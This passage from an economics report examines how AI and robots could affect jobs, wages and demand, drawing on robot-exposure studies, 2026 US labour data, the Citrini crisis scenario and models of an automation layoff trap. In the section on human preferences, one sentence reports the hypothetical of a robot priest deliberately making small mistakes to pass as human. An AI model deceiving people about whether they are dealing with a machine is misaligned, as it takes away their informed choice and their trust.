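Defenders of the argument can answer that robots and computing power are limited, so owners will use them where they earn the most and leave the other jobs to people. This would support wages while the shortage lasted, but factories can make more robots and chips. Restrepo adds that permanent specialisation would unbalance the economy, because the machines' output would keep growing while people's stayed the same. Machines would therefore end up doing all the work that growth depends on. People might keep other jobs, but largely because competition among workers had pushed pay too low for automation to be worthwhile.

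### Will people pay for a human?

The wage ceiling assumes that buyers don't care who does the work. Korinek lists eight reasons why people might keep some jobs. Four of them may fade:

- Companies need time to build and adopt the machines.
- Nobody has written down some of the knowledge a job needs.
- Customers may distrust machines.
- The law requires human judges, doctors and company officers.

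The others could last longer. Parents may want a human carer for their child, sports fans want to watch people compete, many religions require human clergy, and people may have to decide which values AI should follow.

Spending even a small share of income on human work could support many workers if total income grew enough. Suppose a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it to workers. If automation raises its income to 1,000 and people spend 6 per cent of that on services they want from a human, workers still receive 60. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, even when machines could do everything.

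Restrepo doubts that the preference for people would survive a large difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks who would deny a sick child a better AI doctor because it lacked a "human touch". This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but much less so for football, where fans pay to watch people compete. But a sports league employs few players, whereas childcare could employ millions. The preference would also matter only if buyers could tell who was human. Korinek and Suh suggest that a robot priest might deliberately make small mistakes to pass as human.

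If jobs of this kind were all that remained, average pay could be misleading. Edhan and Hellman show that total labour income can shrink while pay in the surviving jobs stays level or rises. If a company cuts its staff from 100 people earning $50,000 each to ten earning $80,000 each, average pay rises by 60 per cent but the wage bill falls by 84 per cent.

### Leontief's horses

Leontief's comparison of workers with horses illustrates both sides of this argument. Korinek points out that horses kept a comparative advantage in some tasks after the combustion engine arrived but still lost much of their economic value. Yet Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has not approached zero. Much of it now pays for riding and racing, where customers want a horse rather than a means of transport. The equivalent work for people would be in sport, the arts and care. Even if total spending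 on such work held steady, it would not necessarily support everyone who had lost other jobs.

The comparison with horses also fails in other ways. Unlike horses, people can retrain for different work and own shares in the companies that make the machines. Those who own machines gain when the machines replace them.

People without capital are closer to the horses' position, but they can trade with one another. Two unemployed neighbours can cut each other's hair and mind each other's children, whatever robot services cost. This is a small version of Restrepo's zone without AGI, and it has the same weakness, since the neighbours must still get food, electricity and housing from an economy that may have little use for their work.

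### The likely order of events

Like Forethought, Korinek expects cognitive work to be automated first if AGI comes soon, because robots that can do any human task will probably take more than five years to develop. The cost of using AI instead would then limit office workers' wages, but not yet plumbers' wages. Highly trained workers would have the most to lose, because the knowledge they had spent years acquiring would no longer earn them higher pay, and many would look for physical work.

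Suppose a country has 60 million office workers and 40 million manual workers. If 20 million office workers switch to manual work, the supply of manual labour rises by half, so demand must also rise by half to prevent pay from falling. Demand could rise that much in some trades, because cheap design and planning would make more building projects worthwhile and investors would want power stations and robot factories built quickly. Pay would be most likely to rise for electricians and others who need long training, and might fall immediately for cleaners and porters.

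Korinek and Suh's analysis of computing power suggests that wages might fall before they rise. As data centres expand, AI takes over more office work and the displaced workers push down pay elsewhere. Once there are no office workers left to displace, additional computing power raises the value of the physical work people still do, because it makes cognitive work more plentiful.

Capable robots would end any period of higher pay for workers whose skills machines can't yet replace. In Restrepo's model, these workers may earn a large premium, which disappears when machines can do the last task that depends on their skills. Pay drops at once if there is already enough computing power, and gradually if there isn't. A gradual decline seems more likely for manual work, because factories have to build each robot.

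Robots would also reach some workplaces much later than others. Korinek expects machines to replace consultants and car workers sooner than government employees, because competition forces private companies to cut costs. Jobs where customers want a human would probably last longest.

This order makes retraining risky. An accountant who spent four years becoming an electrician might qualify when pay was near its peak, then have only a few well-paid years before robots could do the same work.

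## Is automation slow enough for workers to adapt?

An accountant who retrains as an electrician gains little if robots can do the work soon after she qualifies. But if automation is slow, an occupation can shrink a great deal without anyone losing a job. Suppose people work for 40 years and an occupation employs equal numbers of every age. If employers stop hiring, half the jobs will disappear in 20 years as people retire. If half the jobs have to go in seven years, retirement covers only about a third of the cuts, and the other workers affected have to find other work.

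Either way, young people who would have entered the occupation have to look for other work. Much of the evidence so far suggests that robots and AI affect this group most.

### What industrial robots did to jobs

Economists have used nearly the same method to study industrial robots in the United States and Germany. The available robot statistics are broken down by industry but not by town, so researchers estimate each town's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If car makers nationwide add 100 robots for every 1,000 workers, and a tenth of a town's workers make cars, the town's estimated exposure is 10 robots per 1,000 workers. The researchers then check whether jobs and wages grew more slowly in more exposed places.

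A struggling industry might buy robots and cut jobs because of its troubles, making it look as if the robots caused the losses. To reduce this problem, the researchers also look at how many robots the same industries adopted in other rich countries. Those purchases depend more on advances in robotics than on how well local companies are doing.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the method to the United States in *Robots and Jobs*. They found that the places most exposed to robots had not followed different trends before 1990, and that the effect of robots was distinct from that of imports, offshoring or other equipment. According to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, they compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that each new robot eliminated about 6.6 jobs in its area. The estimated national loss was smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots also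 made goods cheaper for people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) report that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

American companies added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the national effect was small. It was much larger around Detroit, where the car industry is concentrated.

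Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that robots caused no overall job loss in Germany, although German industry uses far more robots per worker.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Local areas compared | 722 | 402 |
| Jobs per robot | 6.6 lost locally, 3.3 lost nationally | 1.7 lost in manufacturing, 2.0 gained in services |
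| Wages | Fell | No clear change overall |

The German offset is less certain than these numbers make it seem. In Dauth and colleagues' most complete model, neither the job loss nor the job gain is clearly different from zero by the stricter of their two measures of uncertainty. Most of the gain was in services for other businesses, such as cleaning, security and IT, and some of it may have been existing work that was outsourced. If a car maker replaces its own cleaners with a cleaning company, the statistics show fewer manufacturing jobs and more service jobs, even if the total number of cleaners stays the same.

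Several differences could explain why Germany did better. German employers find it costly to dismiss people, so they often moved workers to new tasks in the same plant. Manufacturing job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. The service jobs appeared mainly where car makers had added robots. Since Germany exports a lot of cars, cheaper production may have led to many more sales.

Workers already in German factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in better-paid work. Those who had to leave lost earnings and did not easily recover. Young people bore most of the adjustment because manufacturers offered them fewer jobs. More of them went to university, so some may have gained in the long run.

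Germany's experience shows that an economy can absorb many industrial robots. But those robots can't clean offices or guard buildings, so people who might have worked in factories could do those jobs instead. Robots able to do most physical work could take the service jobs too, and they might arrive much faster. If a country with 100 million workers bought 3.3 million humanoids in one year, it would add 33 robots per thousand workers, more than 400 times the average yearly increase in the United States between 1993 and 2007.

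### What AI has done so far

The best recent data on AI and jobs come from the United States. They mostly cover office work because few AI-controlled robots are in commercial use.

#### Unemployment and announced layoffs

American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate fell because the labour force, which includes people working or looking for work, shrank by a million, while the number of people in work fell by about 120,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that economists call this a fall "for the wrong reason".

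AI doesn't seem to have caused many people to give up looking for work. Only 328,000 people outside the labour force said they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, and that number was falling. Rainey quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong", on the grounds that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. The unemployment rate doesn't measure that loss, whether or not AI contributed to it.

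Manufacturing employment has grown by 117,000 jobs since December 2025, including 13,000 added in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rainey attributes the November gain partly to investment in AI. This fits Binder's expectation that building the machines that automate work could raise demand for factory workers before those machines replace them. Strong factory hiring now is therefore poor evidence that automation won't replace these workers later.

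American employers announced 692,510 layoffs from January to November 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that decline came from government, where cuts had been unusually high the year before. But technology companies announced 16 per cent more layoffs than in 2025, and insurers announced more than twice as many.

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the year's job cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 21 per cent of the total and 160 per cent more than a year earlier. In November they blamed it for 20,992, over 16 times as many as in October. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that insurers and consumer product makers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut the staff who make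 and deliver its products by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

These counts rely on employers' own explanations. A company may blame AI for job cuts rather than admit to investors that sales are weak, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The cuts blamed on AI also make up less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in the United States in an ordinary year.

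#### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The study used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a fixed set of companies. It sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

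Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. In July 2025 this shortfall was 15 per cent.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Companies hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

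In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI is better at knowledge that someone has written down than at knowledge people pick up through practice. A junior programmer may rely mainly on what she learned from textbooks, while a senior programmer also knows why last year's system failed. If this is right, companies that use AI in place of junior workers could later run short of senior ones, because people become senior by doing junior jobs first.

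The study does not show that AI caused the shortfall, as its authors acknowledge. Employment in exposed occupations was already following a somewhat different trend before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger at ADP's customers than in national surveys. Some critics think higher interest rates explain the gap, because technology companies hired heavily while borrowing was cheap. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies.

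In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same problem in a national survey and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was no higher than usual for the season, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

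Both findings could be correct. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a waiter is missing from the payroll count of young programmers, but the survey counts her as employed. In that case AI would be changing which jobs young people get, and perhaps their future pay, without leaving them out of work.

Research on pay is also unsettled. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment company Apollo, found that real wage growth slowed by 6.7 per cent in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors instead found changes in employment but not in basic pay. The two studies use different data and measures of exposure, and effects this early may be too small for either to measure reliably.

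Freelancers may feel the effects sooner than employees, because a client can stop using them without dismissing anyone. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes research showing that freelancers lost work and income after the arrival of text and image generators that can do their work. Freelancers with strong records were not spared.

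#### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University takes a broader approach, tracking how the share of workers in each occupation has changed since ChatGPT came out, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should be shrinking and the overall mix of jobs changing unusually fast.

In October 2025, Yale Budget Lab researchers found that the mix of US jobs was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that this had begun before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). A year later they still found no clear effect on employment, EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

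Tracking the mix of occupations can reveal a large upheaval, but it would miss a severe one in a small occupation. If programmers are 1 per cent of all workers and a fifth of them lose their jobs, the mix changes by only 0.2 percentage points. This method also cannot detect lower pay within an occupation. The ADP payroll records are better for finding harm to a small group, but they make it harder to tell whether the whole economy is affected.

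Given these sources, it is very unlikely that AI had caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. They are much less useful for predicting what happens next, because they all measure the effects of AI that companies have already adopted, which is usually older than the best available. None covers a period when robots could do most manual work.

### Jobs that companies never fill

A company can automate jobs without laying anyone off. Warehouse workers leave their jobs often, so an employer that installs robots and stops filling vacancies can shrink its workforce quickly.

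In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. The number could exceed 600,000 by 2033, when Amazon expected to sell about twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

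Most of Amazon's million or so robots only move things around, and the arm that picks products from crowded shelves still leaves many items to people. The plan therefore depends on machines that were not yet good enough when the documents were written. If the plan works, the 600,000 missing jobs need not appear in any count of layoffs, because no one would have been hired for them, and the people who would have taken those jobs may never know it.

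This is the same pattern as in German factories and American offices, where existing workers are fairly safe at first but newcomers find fewer openings. The early stage is therefore less painful than mass layoffs would be, but also easier for a government to overlook.

### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, so they still expect its effects to be large. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI most slowly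 where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

Electricity is the best-known precedent for slow adoption. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share took about another 20 years to reach half. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who merely swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange the machines in the order of the work. This usually required a new building.

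Tractors spread slowly for somewhat different reasons. They had been on sale for years by 1920, but American farms still had about 25 million horses and mules that year, and about 3 million in 1960. Early tractors could plough but were poor at tending crops planted in rows. Farm wages were also low, especially during the Depression, so a farmer saved little by replacing a team of horses and the people who looked after it.

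If former office workers compete for manual jobs and push down wages, the lower wages could slow the spread of robots in the same way.

Robots also face obstacles that software does not. Factories usually keep powerful robot arms behind fences, or make them slow down when a person comes near. A two-legged robot may also fall over when someone presses the emergency stop. Until engineers and regulators agree on how to make two-legged robots safe, many employers will have to keep them away from people, which removes much of the advantage of a robot that fits into a human workplace.

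Humanoid robots are also expensive to test. Sellers reports that employers pay Agility Robotics about $500,000 to try its Digit humanoid in their own operations, which would cover a $60,000 salary for more than eight years. At an American BMW plant, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months. Figure then retired them, and BMW is now testing a different company's humanoid in Germany.

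The research firm Gartner predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will take humanoid robots beyond the experimental stage, and fewer than 20 will use them in regular production in factories or supply chains. If so, humanoids will displace very few people this decade. But Gartner counted companies, not robots, and 20 employers as large as Amazon could use a great many robots. The forecast also covers only humanoids, and Gartner expects wheeled machines to outperform them in busy warehouses. Gartner made the forecast in January 2026, before the year's advances in robot models and before IDC raised its forecast for humanoid shipments by half.

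### Why it could be faster this time

People have taken up generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, much faster than they did computers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of working-age Americans had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. About 20 per cent of people used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model came out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey that found 46 per cent of American respondents were using language models at work by the middle of 2025.

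Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such adoption figures exaggerate the change, because they count people who ask a chatbot one question a week, which changes work less than a company redesigning its work around AI. Generative AI also spread quickly because people could use it on phones and computers they already owned. People don't own capable robots, and factories would need years to build enough of them. The fast adoption of chatbots is therefore good evidence about office work but only weak evidence about physical work.

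A stronger reply is that AI could do much of the engineering work that makes robots expensive to install. A robot that learns from spoken instructions, as Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has begun to do, would also need less preparation. When factories switched to electricity, every owner had to find people who understood the new system, whereas a robot driven by capable AI would come with much of the expertise needed to use it.

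AI can't remove every delay, however. A regulator may want to see two years of accident records, which even a very intelligent AI can't produce in a month. Patients may not trust the machine, and the hospital's owners may not have the money for a new building.

New companies could avoid some of these delays. They have no old buildings to convert and no staff to retrain, so they can design everything around robots from the start. If that lets them charge much less, older companies have to automate too or close. Public hospitals and schools face much less of this pressure.

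Delay would not prevent the displacement of workers. Electric motors eventually took over factories, and tractors eventually replaced horses. A slow start can even make the later change more abrupt. Suppose robots improve for ten years while safety rules keep them out of most workplaces. If the rules then change, employers can install machines that are already good and cheap, and displacement that might have taken ten years could happen in two or three.

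Recessions could have a similar effect. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all of the decline in routine jobs in the United States happened during recessions. Companies seem to put off painful reorganisations while business is good. If they do the same with AI, the low unemployment of 2026 doesn't show how many jobs they could already do without.

### How many people can change jobs at once?

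In a normal year, American employers make about 20 million layoffs and dismissals and more than 60 million hires. If machines took over a tenth of American work within a year, they would displace about 16 million people, nearly doubling the usual number who lose their jobs. An economy that already makes so many hires might seem able to cope.

Most ordinary job changes are much easier than those caused by automation. A person who loses a job at one warehouse can usually apply to another that does the same work. But automation can reduce demand for an occupation everywhere, so its workers have to learn something new while many others are trying to do the same. Even in Germany, where the effects were comparatively mild, factory workers who left their original employers had trouble finding jobs in similar industries, because those industries were also adopting robots.

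Experienced workers can lose a lot of income even when they find new jobs. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling companies. Five or six years later, they were still earning about 25 per cent less than if they had kept their jobs. Much of what they knew had been useful only to their old employer or industry.

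Retraining helps, but less than its supporters often hope. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman (2018) studied an American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. He compared workers whose applications went to lenient officials with workers whose applications went to strict ones, so chance played a large part in who got help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of the decade they were no longer earning more per year. The advantage might disappear sooner if machines kept learning new tasks during that time.

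AI could also make it easier to change jobs. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant helped them solve 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. A similar assistant might help a former accountant work as an electrician after one year of training instead of four. But it would also make experience less valuable, so more people could compete for the job and its pay might fall.

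The largest shift between occupations so far was the move out of farming. Farm work fell from about 40 per cent of American jobs in 1900 to about 2 per cent in 2000, or less than half a percentage point a year. Much of the change happened between generations, as farmers' children took jobs in towns. If machines took over a tenth of all work in a single year, that would equal more than a quarter of the century's shift out of farming, and almost none of the adjustment could come from children growing up and choosing other careers.

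At first, robots would probably displace workers more slowly than workers retire. Ten million new humanoids a year could replace only about 0.8 per cent of the world's workers annually, while about 2.5 per cent retire each year if careers last 40 years. In principle, retirement could absorb the loss. But young people would still need enough openings, and a country that bought a large share of the robots could lose jobs faster than its workers retire.

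The margin would not last long if production kept growing. If output doubled every nine months, then in about 14 months factories would be making enough robots to replace 2.5 per cent of the world's workers a year, which is about the share that retires. A year and a half later, robots could replace people four times as fast as people retire. Reaching that point would take about 32 months in total, which is usually less time than an electrician's apprenticeship.

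## Could lost wages bring down the economy?

Workers spend most of what they earn, so when a company replaces its staff with machines, other businesses lose some of their sales. If this happened everywhere at once, it might start a spiral in which falling sales lead companies to cut more staff, who then spend less. The world could then fall into a depression even though it was able to produce more than ever.

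Ordinary layoffs have the same effect, but it normally fades. Suppose employers cut wages by 100 in total, and the people affected spend 50 less because savings and unemployment benefits cover the rest. Businesses that lose 50 in sales pay out 50 less in wages and profits, and the people who relied on that money spend 25 less. The next rounds remove 12.5 and then 6.25. Because each round is half the size of the one before, the total drop in spending levels off at 100. With AI, the fear is that falling sales would push companies to automate more to save money, so each round would bring new layoffs.

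### An imagined crisis in 2028

The best-known account of such a spiral is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which became famous as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by the investment research firm Citrini Research. The essay, which the firm calls a scenario and not a prediction, is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below their peak.

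In the scenario, AI takes over the work of programmers, advisers and managers, and companies spend much of the savings on more AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 becomes a driver earning $45,000, and many others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. Job losses among well-paid workers reduce consumer spending sharply, because the top 10 per cent of earners account for more than half of it in America. A 2 per cent fall in office employment therefore cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent. The cut comes two or three quarters after the job losses, because these workers live on their savings before they change their habits.

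Citrini published the essay on a Sunday in February 2026. The next day the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 800 points, and Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that IBM lost nearly 13 per cent and the investment company KKR 9 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman agreed in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay may have played a role, but pointed out that investors were also worried about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. The fall shows that investors were nervous, but it is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

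The first part of the scenario, in which layoffs spread through 2026 and job openings fall sharply by October, has not come true. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs think the layoffs are only delayed. They expect near-full employment to last through 2027 and AI to displace more people in later years (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

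#### Mortgages and bank losses

Lost wages can turn into a financial crisis when people can't repay their debts. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. Citrini's scenario concerns borrowers with excellent credit who took out 30-year loans expecting to keep earning about as much. When they lose their jobs, they cut other spending and use their savings to keep paying the mortgage, so shops suffer before banks do. Later, some of them fall behind. House prices drop because potential buyers have lost income too.

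Banks can turn a small loss into a much larger cut in lending. Suppose a bank has lent out 100, of which 90 came from depositors and 10 is its own capital. Borrowers fail to repay loans worth 5, and the bank recovers half of that by selling their homes. The loss of 2.5 reduces its capital to 7.5. If it wants to keep capital at 10 per cent of its loans, it can now lend only 75. Businesses and home buyers lose 25 in credit, ten times the bank's loss, and some of those businesses then cut staff.

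Citrini also worries about *private credit*, which is money that investment funds lend directly to companies. It estimates this market at more than $2.5 trillion in 2026. Many of the loans went to software companies, whose customers may soon use AI to write their own programs. Investors can't withdraw their money from these funds at short notice, so a run is less likely than at a bank. But some fund managers also own life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same loans. If the loans failed, households could lose part of their retirement money.

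The $13 trillion is the size of the mortgage market, and any loss would be much smaller. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and lenders recovered 60 per cent of that amount, lenders would lose about $520 billion. Even in Citrini's scenario, missed payments are still well below 2008 levels in June 2028. Citrini accepts that a central bank can contain financial damage by cutting interest rates and buying bad loans, but argues that this would not make employers want to hire the borrowers again.

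#### Tax revenue

Taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that automation could therefore cause fiscal crises. They use a formula by Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could collect from these taxes, as a share of national income:

labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how sensitive the taxable amount of labour is to the tax. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of national income. If the labour share falls to 30 per cent, the maximum falls to 23 per cent.

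In money terms, the maximum would still nearly double if national income tripled in the meantime. The danger is greatest if wages fall before production has grown much, because more people would need benefits while the government collected less tax. In Citrini's scenario, federal revenue is 12 per cent below forecast by early 2028. Taxes on profits could make up the difference, but Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies are good at moving profits to low-tax countries.

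### Why companies might keep cutting

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competing companies to show why they might keep laying off workers even if they can see that they are losing customers as a result.

Two quantities drive the model. The *saving per task* is the wage minus the cost of having a machine do the work. The *demand lost per task* is the spending that an industry loses when a machine replaces a worker:

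wage × share of income that workers spend in the industry × share of lost pay that nothing replaces

A company that automates a task keeps the whole saving. But if ten equal companies sell to the same customers, it bears only a tenth of the lost demand, and its rivals bear the rest.

Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and a machine costs 0.3, so automating the task saves 0.7. Workers spend half of their income in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of the pay they lose. They therefore lose 0.7 of income per task, which reduces demand in the industry by 0.35. Shared equally among ten companies, this loss is only 0.035 for the company that automates, and with hundreds of companies it is almost nothing.

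Some tasks are harder to automate than others. With a friction of 1, the cost of automating a task rises steadily from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A company with very many competitors ignores the lost demand and automates 70 per cent of tasks, the point where the next task would cost as much to automate as the 0.7 it saves. If all the companies decided together, they would subtract the 0.35 of lost demand from that saving and stop at 35 per cent.

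| Per worker originally employed | 35% of tasks automated | 70% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages, after paying for machines | 0.245 | 0.490 |
| Cost of fitting the machines in | 0.061 | 0.245 |
| Lost sales | 0.123 | 0.245 |
| **Gain in profit** | **0.061** | **0** |
| Workers' income (originally 1) | 0.755 | 0.510 |

Competition therefore eliminates the whole gain in profit, and workers lose twice as much income as they would if companies cooperated. A company that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would give up its own savings from automation. An agreement between companies to automate less would fail because each would profit by breaking it.

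The gain is zero only because of the numbers in this example. If a machine cost 0.5, companies would automate half of the tasks and end up with 0.05 less profit than before. If it cost 0.1, they would automate 90 per cent and gain 0.09. Owners are therefore most likely to lose when machines are only moderately cheaper than people, while workers lose more as machines get cheaper.

The result also depends on how well displaced workers recover, and the trap is serious only if most of them can't find decent work. The Pennsylvania workers in the 1993 study eventually regained about three-quarters of their old pay through new work. With that figure in the example, companies acting together would automate 57.5 per cent of tasks, fairly close to the 70 per cent they reach by competing. Competition would cost them only about 5 per cent of the possible gain in profit. If new jobs paid more than the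 old ones, competing companies would automate too little.

#### What the model leaves out

In the baseline model, companies automate too much and their profits fall, but production doesn't, so the result is much milder than a depression. Each task yields the same output whether a person or a machine does it, and companies sell everything they make. When customers have less to spend, the price drops until all the goods are sold. The "lost sales" are therefore lower prices for the same goods, which hurt the companies but help anyone who still has an income.

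It also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this and other assumptions in turn:

- **More productive machines** make the problem worse. Each company automates further to take customers from its rivals, but when all of them do so, nobody gains any. Prices also fall, however, so each dollar buys more, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare misses this benefit.
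- **Falling wages** make automation less attractive. But they remove the incentive completely only when people have become about as cheap as machines, and by then workers have little to spend anyway.
- **New companies** don't solve the problem and can make it worse, because each company in a more crowded market bears a smaller share of the lost demand.
- **Owners' spending** reduces the problem. In the simplest case, without the cost of fitting machines in, automation stops reducing demand if owners spend a large enough share of their profits in the industry. The share needed is the demand lost divided by the saving, or 0.35 / 0.7, which is half.

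Owners of software companies are unlikely to spend half of their profits on software, but they could much more easily spend half across the whole economy, especially if building factories counts as spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, since workers laid off in one industry buy less from all of them, but owners also buy from all of them. A model of one industry with no investment boom can't show whether the whole economy would shrink.

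The model is best seen as an explanation of why companies wouldn't stop automating by themselves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for its effects to be visible, and they conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the incentive.

### How production could fall

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model a whole economy in which production can fall. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save much of their income. When machines take over more tasks, income moves from workers to owners, and total spending falls. Companies expect weak sales, so they don't invest enough to make up for the lost spending.

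In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, the share of income that goes to capital rises from 40 to 43 per cent. If everyone stayed employed, the new machines would eventually raise production by 10 per cent. But if the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged after allowing for inflation, the model's equations imply that production falls by about 7 per cent. Workers get a smaller share of a smaller total, so their income drops by nearly 12 per cent. Fornaro and Wolf chose these numbers as an illustration and say they aren't predicting a slump.

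The same machines cause a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. Companies invest heavily at first. Workers' spending drops for a while, then rises above its original level as production grows. But the central bank could fail if it needs to cut interest rates further below zero than it can. It could also fail if it won't accept higher inflation, because full employment may require lower real wages in the early years. Employers rarely cut pay directly, so real wages fall mainly when prices rise.

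Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, raised a similar problem in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026). She warned that lower interest rates might not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation.

Past data offer a rough check on the model. According to Citrini Research, the American labour share fell from 64 per cent in 1974 to 56 per cent in 2024. That is more than twice the change in Fornaro and Wolf's example, yet production still grew a great deal. Interest rates fell far after the early 1980s and were near zero for years after 2008. So a falling labour share need not cause a slump, but central banks may now have less room to cut rates to prevent one than in the 1980s.

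### Could other spending replace wages?

Citrini gives the example of a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its employees lose $30 million a year. AI suppliers receive half of that, and the other half becomes profit. The money still exists, so total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of it than the employees did and nobody borrows the rest to invest.

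Citrini imagines "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary consumers. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, replies that every sale is also a purchase, so if output rises, consumers, investors, governments or foreigners must be spending more.

This is true, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Suppose a country produces 100, of which people consume 70, companies invest 20 and the government buys 10. If consumption falls by 10 and investment rises by 10, the country still produces 100. If consumption falls by 10 and investment stays the same, it produces only 90. Total spending equals output in both cases. The identity means that output can't boom while total spending collapses, but both could fall together, as they do in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

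#### Lower prices

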